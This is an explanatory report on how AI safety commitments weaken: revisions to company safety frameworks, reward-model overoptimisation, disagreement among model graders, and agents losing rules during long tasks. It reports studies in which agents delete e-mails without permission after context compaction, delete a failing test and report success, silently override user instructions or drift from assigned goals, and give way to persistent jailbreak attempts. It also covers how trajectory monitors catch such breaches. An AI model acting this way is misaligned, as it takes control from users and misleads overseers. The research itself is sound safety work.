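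In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework narrowed a security standard in a footnote. Previously, the standard did not require protection against insiders who were both highly sophisticated and controlled by a foreign state. The new version excluded insiders who met either description. Anthropic called the revision minor and published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every change. That same month, it put the safeguards at that level into effect for the first time.

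Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, removed the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic instead promised to delay development as needed while it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similarly capable model. The delay would last "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy in the post announcing it. First, its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security against the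 most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, but said that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic proposed and explained this change as a whole, so it was an open amendment rather than rule drift. It had also warned in earlier versions that it might loosen key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Whether its reasons justify the change is harder to judge. Anthropic did not claim that the danger was smaller than it had thought. Its third reason, that the safeguards may be impossible to build in time, describes the situation in which it had promised to pause. The best argument for the change is that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors carried on. That depends on how far behind they are and whether any of them would stop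 too, and Anthropic estimated neither in its post.

### The changes behind the large one

The pause pledge attracted so much attention that the rest of version 3.0 was easy to overlook. Anthropic explained why it was loosening its commitments and what it would do instead. It would publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with nonbinding goals, publicly grade itself against them, and publish Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Yet Zhu found that Anthropic did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes in its account under the strict reading, and left out 27 of them completely.

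One of those 27 was the removal of Anthropic's promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have a threshold. The promise protected against dangers the company had not fully defined, an area where Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero.

Another was that Anthropic moved its plans for security audits to a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Version 2.2 had described the audits in some detail, including tests by well-known outside experts. The compliance document says that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The move might still give the commitment more legal force, because Anthropic uses the compliance document to meet its obligations under new laws.

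Anthropic partially announced a third change. It had promised a full assessment whenever a model became notably more capable, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute. This measure combines computing power with training efficiency. In the post, Anthropic gave the schedule for the new Risk Reports but did not mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. Under a calendar schedule, models can improve more between assessments when progress speeds up, though later versions of the framework also cover updates between reports.

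Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. It described version 3.1 as two minor clarifications and some style edits, but Zhu counted four weakened commitments and one new one. Version 3.2 strengthened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

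One clarification in version 3.1 concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 had set a threshold at compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic said it meant the first. That is probably the harder threshold to reach, because progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity may not double the rate of progress. Unlike DeepMind, Anthropic kept the dates in its definition.

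Anthropic then changed its threshold for automated AI research again in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous report. In February, Anthropic had said that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached an earlier version of this threshold. Companies naturally find flaws in a definition when they first have to apply it. But that is also when a stricter reading would restrict them most, so changes made then deserve the closest comparison with the original.

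In October 2026 Anthropic removed a goal from its Roadmap after meeting it early. The goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outside participants in its reward scheme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the goal's original wording and the date the company set it, so readers can compare the result with the goal.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, which may increase the pressure on the policy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worries the sale will push the company harder to stay ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's prospectus discussed further policy updates, intended to keep humans in control of AI development. Also on 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt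 säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had put part of the policy into effect.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI tied its safeguards to its competitors' behaviour ten months before Anthropic did. Version 2 of its framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI's two danger levels, without comparable protection. OpenAI announced this in its list of changes but did not mention there that it had dropped its commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, leaving only a clause that allows outside evaluation at its discretion. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

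These clauses have a sensible basis, because if a dangerous capability is already available everywhere, one company's restrictions may inconvenience its customers without making anyone safer. But the clauses also replace a fixed standard with one that moves when competitors change theirs. Suppose three companies each require ten safeguards, and each may drop one whenever a competitor has fewer. If one company drops to nine for its own reasons, the others can follow. If another then drops to eight, the rest can follow again without anyone having to decide that eight are enough. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively in this way.

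Meta openly changed what happens when a model reaches its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", though it still requires strong evidence that the mitigations work. It had made a less visible change a year earlier, in March 2025, when it replaced its framework file without changing the version number. The new file omitted wording that had extended the framework to models that matched the most advanced ones, so it now covered only models that exceeded them.

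The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. It concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. Its seven reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change made in version 3.0 of its safety framework. The institute campaigns on AI risk and the reviewers chose their own weights, so the grades are expert opinion rather than measurement. The finding about pause pledges is easier to check because it rests on published texts.

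Anthropic still received the highest overall grade, and it also came first in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, with 34% against a median of 18%. Rankings compare companies at one moment, so a company can weaken its framework and still rank first, and the rankings can't show whether frameworks have changed across the whole group. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state the maximum risk they would accept, as a probability and a severity, partly because any later increase would then be visible. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this criterion.

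### What companies must now explain

Two jurisdictions regulate these revisions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least once a year. They must record how and why each update changed the framework, and send the updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

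A company can meet either duty with a general explanation, because neither requires it to list the commitments it changed. Zhu found a strict rate of 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but they show no improvement so far. SB 53 also does not define "material modification", so people could dispute whether a company such as xAI owed the public an explanation in June 2026.

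The California law also allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. A company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance document contains no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models.

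Outsiders have begun to keep records of these changes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs an AI Policy Watchtower that logs edits to companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu's collection stores each file with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing fingerprints can expose replacements like Meta's. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label, though most of them had only trivial differences. Outside records can also preserve texts that companies later withdraw. Anthropic published a list of changes to its compliance document but withdrew the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list.

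Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether each change strengthens or weakens it. A long account does not replace such a list. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words and a strict rate of 67%. DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had six items in 358 words and the lowest strict rate, 48%.

A redline would satisfy the proposed duty, and Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions. The redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, two of which a reader would have missed in the accompanying notes. But it also marked six trivial edits, and for two of the five material changes, Anthropic did not publish any statement of whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Redlines also work badly for complete rewrites because they mark almost everything. A list of changed commitments would have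 been most useful for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite and had no redline.

A list of changes or a redline normally compares a new version with the one just before it. Someone who read all of Anthropic's redlines would still have to piece together how an unconditional promise to pause became one that depends on having a lead. Anthropic could show the whole change by also publishing a comparison with version 1.0, which is still online. The EU's AI Office could do the same for every company that has signed the Code, starting from the first version each one submitted.

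## How training can change what a rule means to an AI model

Training can change how an AI model applies a written rule while the rule's wording stays the same. Outsiders therefore can't detect the change by comparing two versions of the text, as they can when a company rewrites its safety framework.

Companies describe how their models should behave in documents called constitutions or model specifications, and use a grader to train the models to follow these documents. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, the grader is also a model. It chooses which of two answers better follows a written principle, and training then makes answers like that one more likely. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this grader to a judge. Under the rule "minimize harm", one grader might count only physical injury,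 while another might include hurt feelings. A model trained with the first grader learns that insults are acceptable, whatever the rule's writers intended, because training rewards the answers the grader prefers.

### Optimising against a flawed grader

The grader can also be a reward model, which learns from many human choices to predict which answer people would prefer. Because it is only a proxy for those people, optimising against it can create a gap between its scores and their actual preferences, like the gap between cars' emissions in Europe's official test and on the road.

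Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this gap in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human grading at the necessary scale would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

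In the simplest method, called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. A larger n means more pressure. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moved the answers from the original model's usual ones with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the true score followed

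R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Distance d | Answers to choose from | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Picking from 22,000 answers gives no better result than picking from six, even though the score from the small reward model keeps rising. Gao and colleagues based the formula on results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found a similar rise and fall for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, and described it with R = d(α − β log d).

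Gao and colleagues think true quality fell mainly because the pressure produced answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random errors in the reward model's scores would not explain the fall. They would waste some of the pressure on answers with lucky scores, but true quality would still rise in the simple cases the team analysed.

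The researchers' reinforcement learning algorithm discouraged each update from moving the model far from a recent version of itself, which is a last-step comparison. Developers can also penalise distance from the original model, which is a fixed-reference comparison. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and gave no better true score at a given distance, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. They also pointed out that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially without moving it far by this measure.

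Stopping early helps only if developers know where to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the answer depends on the amount of human feedback. They found that the largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learnt from and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, more pressure brings no further gain and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so a thousand times as much feedback only doubles the useful pressure and raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

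The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well in several of them. Their proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, but real reward models generalise. So far they have tested the formula only by selecting among a model's answers, not by training the model, and they have not tested it with human preferences.

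A more accurate grader does not always produce a better model either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories, using other language models as graders. Graders that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with a larger reference judge more often, on a fixed set of story pairs, than graders that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the graders that answered at once produced the model with the higher peak rating from that judge.

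In one run with a reasoning grader, the writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. The same grader without its special training was less accurate on the fixed pairs, yet its writer was rated 542 at that step. The two kinds of grader had also been trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The reference judge was also a model, trained on Reddit votes, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

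These experiments are good evidence of change in small steps because Raychev and colleagues rated the writer every ten training steps, and Gao and colleagues tracked the true score along its whole path. If the reference is right, the decline is also erosion, because training defeats the purpose of the grading while the grader's scores rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so these methods have the same problem.

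### One text, several readings

A grader has to interpret the rules it applies, even if nobody optimises against it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models OpenAI's full Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, and asked them whether 5,000 responses complied. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as breaking the rules or unclear, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 68% of responses. If each had flagged its share of responses at random, they would have agreed on about 51%.

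One user asked for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the response provided one. o3 judged that the response complied because it said nothing false, while Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. In another case o3 was stricter, objecting that an explanation of how banks assess loans lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude accepted the explanation. Adjusting each grader's overall strictness would therefore not make them agree.

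Zhang and colleagues had designed their requests to force a choice between two values, so everyday requests might cause less disagreement. A study by He and colleagues instead used real conversations with chatbots, with five open models as graders. It adapted 56 rules from an early version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of these rules, at least one grader disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one grader disagreed in over 85% of them.

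Part of this disagreement may arise because He and colleagues took principles written for choosing the better of two answers and turned them into requirements that a single answer either meets or fails. For example, it is hard to say whether a soup recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit, but easier to say which of two recipes is more considerate.

Both studies compared graders at a single point in time, so they show how far a rule's meaning could drift, not that it has drifted. This matters because a company can replace its grader. If it used Claude 4 Sonnet to check those 5,000 responses and then switched to o3, the share it flagged would fall from 48% to 36% without anyone editing the rules. That would be a single large change, but a company that checked only the text of the rules would miss it.

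### Borrowing from the courts

He and colleagues propose to narrow the disagreement with methods from statutory interpretation, the principles judges use to read legislation. In one experiment, they told all five graders to read a rule in the same way. They tried twelve approaches, including a narrow reading that keeps to the literal text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the graders agree and rises as they split more evenly. For example, a three-to-two split among five graders has an entropy of 0.97.

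They tested the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For each rule, entropy was at or near its highest when the models were given no instruction. Many of the approaches lowered entropy for some rules, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Models can also agree on an incorrect reading, and someone still has to choose between the narrow and the broad approach. Without instruction, all five models leaned towards the broad one.

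The other proposal is to rewrite ambiguous rules, as legislatures and agencies do. A model suggested new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement among twelve simulated interpreters. This cut the entropy for one rule from 0.265 to 0.027. The original said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the revision said that it must not "promote or condone" them. (One passage in the paper gives the two versions in the opposite order, but its lists of rules agree on this one.)

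The revision is easier to apply because it replaces a duty to speak against something with a weaker duty not to support it. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so graders could reasonably disagree about it under the original rule, but it plainly doesn't promote torture either. By Zhu's standard for company frameworks, the change is material because it weakens the obligation. Yet most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial shift in meaning.

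The researchers compared two ways of producing the revisions. One began each round from the previous round's wording and kept the version that caused the least disagreement. The other also rewarded wordings that stayed close to the original rule, and the people who checked the results found that its revisions changed the meaning less. This is consistent with the argument for comparing revisions to a fixed reference, though the methods also differed in other ways. The second method measured closeness by counting changed characters, which is a poor guide to meaning because replacing "must" with "may" changes only three letters.

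### Graders whose standards move

People who grade AI outputs may also change their standards as they work. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine professionals use a tool for checking a language model's outputs. The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but they learned from grading what those criteria should be, so they added new ones and reinterpreted old ones.

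Much of this may be adaptation, since someone who meets an unexpected kind of mistake learns something about the task, just as Hart's rule-makers learn what they want when the electric toy car arrives. But the early and later grades then follow different standards, and a reward model trained on both learns a mixture that nobody chose. The study had only nine people and didn't measure how far each person's standards moved, so it shows that standards change during grading, but not that they move steadily in one direction.

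When a model has been over-optimised against a reward model, developers usually collect fresh human judgements on its latest answers and train a new reward model from them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d from the starting model into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final score, where β is a fitted constant. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

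That calculation assumes that the people supplying the judgements keep the same standard. If they have become more tolerant, each new grader will learn the more tolerant standard and agree well with the newest labels. A frozen grader avoids this, but it becomes less reliable as the model's answers grow less like the ones the grader was trained on. Developers who retrain their graders therefore need some of the old cases to check them against.

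There is less evidence on whether model graders drift. The graders in Raychev and colleagues' experiments were frozen, so the ratings fell because the writer changed. A frozen model that judges each case in a new conversation doesn't remember earlier cases, so they can't shift its judgment. The grading can still change if someone edits the model's instructions or replaces it with a newer version, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor He and colleagues tracked a grader across such changes.

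### Systems that train on their own output

Some experimental systems have no outside grader. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied two of them, both built from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. In the first, one agent wrote questions and another learnt by answering them. The results were used to update the questioner, so the questions changed along with the agent answering them. In the second, agents discussed topics and stored summaries of what they had learnt. Each system ran for 20 rounds without human correction.

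After every round, the researchers gave the agents the same two tests. The first combined 50 harmful requests with an automated attack that searches for text likely to make a model comply. Another model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, judged how often the attack succeeded, and the answers were also rated for harm from 1 to 5. The second test was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions on subjects such as health and law.

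In the question-writing system, the average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, the attack succeeded more often, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. The discussion system lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because mistakes spread from one agent to another through the summaries. Wang and colleagues tested every round with the same questions, so their results are evidence of gradual change, not just a difference between start and end. Some rounds went against the trend, particularly in the question-writing system.

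The result is weaker evidence that isolation caused the decline, because the researchers did not run a matching system with outside correction, which might have declined too. Earlier work, including the 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues that supplied the harm scale, had found that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. The starting score of 3.6 also means that the attack was already drawing out quite harmful answers.

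Wang and colleagues report a decline in two systems, but they also argue that no isolated society of agents can keep improving itself and stay safe. They compare the loss of safety to the rise of entropy, or disorder, in a closed physical system. According to their central inequality, a system cut off from human standards can't gain information about them. That is plausible, but the information could stay constant, and an agent may know what people consider safe and still act unsafely.

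Their theorem about decline also assumes that some safe behaviour has become so rare that it is often missing from a round's training data, and that behaviour missing from the data becomes rarer still. If one output in a thousand shows a certain kind of careful refusal, and each round trains on a thousand outputs, the refusal will be absent from about 37% of rounds. Researchers could test this idea by training on ten thousand outputs per round. The refusal would then almost never be missing, so the decline should slow if the idea is right.

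The paper's thermodynamics adds nothing to this. The paper describes safety as a state of low entropy, then recommends more varied outputs, which have higher entropy, to keep agents safe. It also compares a bot stuck on one reply to the "heat death" of a physical system, although heat death is a state of maximum entropy and endless repetition has almost none. The paper also gives examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, such as agents elaborating an invented religion called Crustafarianism. But a selection of striking posts can't show how often agents behave this way or whether their behavior is getting worse.

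Among other remedies, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the agents with the original model every few rounds and restoring an earlier version if the agents have moved too far. They did not test this remedy, but running it alongside an uncorrected system would have provided the comparison their experiment lacks.

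## How AI agents lose constraints during long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by reading files, running code or sending messages. It may follow a rule at the start of a task and break it hours later, even though nobody has retrained the model or edited the rule. This can happen because the rule changes or disappears when the agent summarises its work or hands part of it to another agent. It can also happen when the rule stays the same, if the agent takes a series of steps that each look harmless but together break it.

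Suppose a user tells an agent not to share customer data outside the company. If the agent's notes shorten this to "be careful with customer data", the rule itself has changed. The agent can also break the rule while its wording stays the same, by copying customer records into a working file, writing a report from the file and e-mailing the report to a supplier. Someone who checks each step separately may miss this breach, so catching it requires looking at the trajectory, the whole sequence of the agent's actions and observations. Researchers call both failures drift, but restoring the original wording fixes only the first.

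### From "do not delete" to "clean up"

Li and colleagues define constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* and describe five forms of it, with examples from coding agents.

| Form of drift | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent omits a rule or recalls it loosely | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
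| Authority | Permission widens as agents delegate work | Permission to inspect becomes permission to edit live settings |
| Information flow | Sensitive content passes through messages, memory or tools | A secret access key ends up in a message between agents |
| Accountability | The log doesn't show why an action was allowable | Nobody can show that a user authorised a deletion |
| Utility-induced | The agent succeeds by weakening a rule | It deletes a failing test, then reports success |

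In the memory example, "auth" is the part of a program that handles logins. The original rule forbids the agent to delete anything outside that part. The new version is an instruction to delete whatever the agent judges irrelevant, which is roughly what the original rule prohibited.

Only the memory and authority examples clearly involve a change in what a rule says. An agent can put a secret key in a message even when every agent involved still has the correct rule. The examples are illustrations rather than logged incidents, so they don't show how often each kind of drift occurs.

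### What agents leave out of their summaries

The best evidence on memory concerns compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task approaches that limit, the software running the agent typically has a model summarise the work so far, then discards the history and continues from the summary.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents the task of rebuilding a program without its source code. Three rules prohibited copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the one before it, so once a rule was left out, later summaries could not recover it. The models left rules out despite instructions to preserve constraints. Claude Opus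 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

A developer who watched only task scores might not notice that an agent had lost constraints. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether compaction happened early and often or late and rarely. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can work out what it is building by rereading its own files, whereas a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. It lost 6% of the feature requirements, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

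An agent that has lost a rule won't necessarily break it. In the program-rebuilding runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so missing rules can't explain why it started. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested more directly whether losing a rule leads to breaking it. Seven models received a rule, such as never e-mailing anyone outside the company, then did routine work and were asked to take the forbidden action. No model broke the rule while it was still in context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of episodes. Models that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time.

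Models varied widely around this average. After compaction, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash broke one in 4% of episodes, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59%. GLM did well largely because of its summaries. In a smaller test on company-specific rules, it broke them 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's.

Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. A model may refuse to reveal a customer's social security number without being told to, but it can't guess that purchases above $100 need approval. Chen kept the summaries very short. In a separate test, raising the word limit from 15 to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%, so the 50-point increase may not apply to products that write longer summaries.

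In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary, but afterwards it deleted e-mails without permission in 30% of sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. This is erosion because the user never agreed to give up control. If the user had replied "go ahead" first, the same deletions would have followed an open change to the rule.

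These studies mainly measure whether agents retain a rule, not whether they come to interpret a retained rule differently. The evidence that agents lose rules is therefore much better than the evidence that they gradually reinterpret them.

### Keeping rules outside the conversation

The simplest remedy is to copy the original wording back into the agent's context after every compaction, which gives the agent a fixed reference. When Chen did this, violations returned to zero, and the copied text took about 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The remedy may not always work so well, since repeating the instruction after compaction in the e-mail experiment reduced unauthorised deletions only from 30% of sessions to 13%.

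Some products already reload certain rules. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent rereads a project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. Rules that apply only to particular folders are lost in the summary until the agent next opens a matching file. The same rule can therefore last longer or shorter depending on where the user saved it.

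Li and colleagues propose a more thorough system called constraint state governance. It stores each safety-critical rule as a signed record containing a digital fingerprint of the original text, a test that software can run, and the rule's scope, expiry date and version number. Before an agent deletes a file, sends data out or takes another critical action, a separate program checks that the agent has the current version of the rules, that its permission covers the action and that the action passes every test. It then allows or blocks the action and logs the decision in a way that exposes later tampering.

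In the "auth" example, the agent's notes might still read "clean up irrelevant files", but the program doesn't rely on the notes, so it would block a deletion elsewhere. People can still change the rule by issuing a new version. Experience from training can prompt a proposal to relax a rule, but the proposal has to go through the same governance process.

Li and colleagues tested part of this idea by replaying 4,979 recorded runs in which groups of agents handled private information. The table shows the share of runs with a leak.

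| Protection | In the final answer | Between agents | In shared memory | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Check on every recorded transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

Filtering the final answer made the visible result look safe but left almost all the internal leaks in place. Checking every transfer removed most of them. But the test replayed finished runs, so the agents couldn't respond to the missing information by giving up or looking for another route. The replay also covered only information flow and logging, not whether the system would preserve a rule through summaries or delegation.

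A stricter check isn't always better. In another test, the strictest policy prevented every forbidden disclosure but removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A more balanced policy kept all the permitted information but let forbidden content through in 1.7% of runs.

Someone also has to turn each rule into a test. A signature can show that nobody has altered the test, but not that the test matches what the user meant by "be careful with this data". Li and colleagues accept that some rules will still need human judgement. A mistaken test would at least stay in one place, where people could inspect and correct it.

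### Harmless steps that add up

Even a perfectly preserved rule may not prevent a breach when each action leading to it looks acceptable on its own. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, tried to predict such breaches. They recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet across 40 simulated tasks. At each step they noted the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether it could undo its latest action. They then used twelve rules to convert these facts into one of five risk levels.

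They then modelled the levels as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next level depends only on the current one. The table gives their estimates for a single step.

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | Under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
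| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

Every agent in this model eventually commits a violation because risk never falls, every other level can lead to the "violated" level, no agent can leave that level, and there is no level for a finished task. An agent at the critical level has a 48% chance of avoiding a violation for 10 more steps (0.93¹⁰), but only a 3% chance for 50. Real agents stop when they finish their work. The recorded runs averaged about eight steps, and 171 of the 357 ended without a violation.

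Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain to each of four kinds of task. Their monitor raises an alarm when the chance of a violation within the next few steps passes a threshold. On 72 test traces, it caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step on its own caught 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. Showing that model the three most recent actions increased its detection rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

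Much of the monitor's advantage may come from information about the type of task. Every communication trace and 80% of data-handling traces contained a violation, compared with 3% to 4% for debugging and system administration. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, whatever the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full collection (97%), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor's main contribution would then be early warning, which averaged 3.7 steps.

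The labels are also rough. Dhodapkar and Pishori assigned most of them from the tools and files the agent used, without checking what it sent. An agent that read customer records, removed every personal detail and e-mailed a harmless summary could still be labelled as having leaked data. The monitor used the same scoring system as the labels, while the language model had to decide for itself what counted as a violation, so some of the language model's apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments.

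The test set contained only 38 violations and 34 safe runs, so the false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 5% and 27%. Apart from 19 extra traces from Claude Haiku, all the evidence came from one model.

### Newer agents that kept to their goals

Experiments on goal drift test whether an agent keeps pursuing its assigned objective. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio and pressured them to pursue a competing goal. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens, and every agent tested drifted to some degree.

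In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. They told agents to maximise profit while messages urged them to favour low emissions. For a fully invested portfolio, the drift score was the share of money in the wrong stocks. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models stayed at or very near zero for all 30 steps.

Newer models often lost that stability when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued in the same direction, as if the earlier trades were a precedent. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and GPT-5-mini did so reliably only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares it already held. Some apparent drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

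Menon and colleagues also replaced the assigned goal partway through some runs. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. An agent that always follows its first instructions can therefore fail too, because its operator may have changed them for a good reason.

Coding agents may resist some kinds of drift more than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon those values. Violations tended to increase during a run. An agent may have good reason to question an instruction that threatens privacy, but if it silently overrides the instruction, it takes the decision away from the user.

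### Persistent users

Conversations can also weaken a model's refusals. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user. A safety classifier judged 85–100% of first replies safe. The range fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first.

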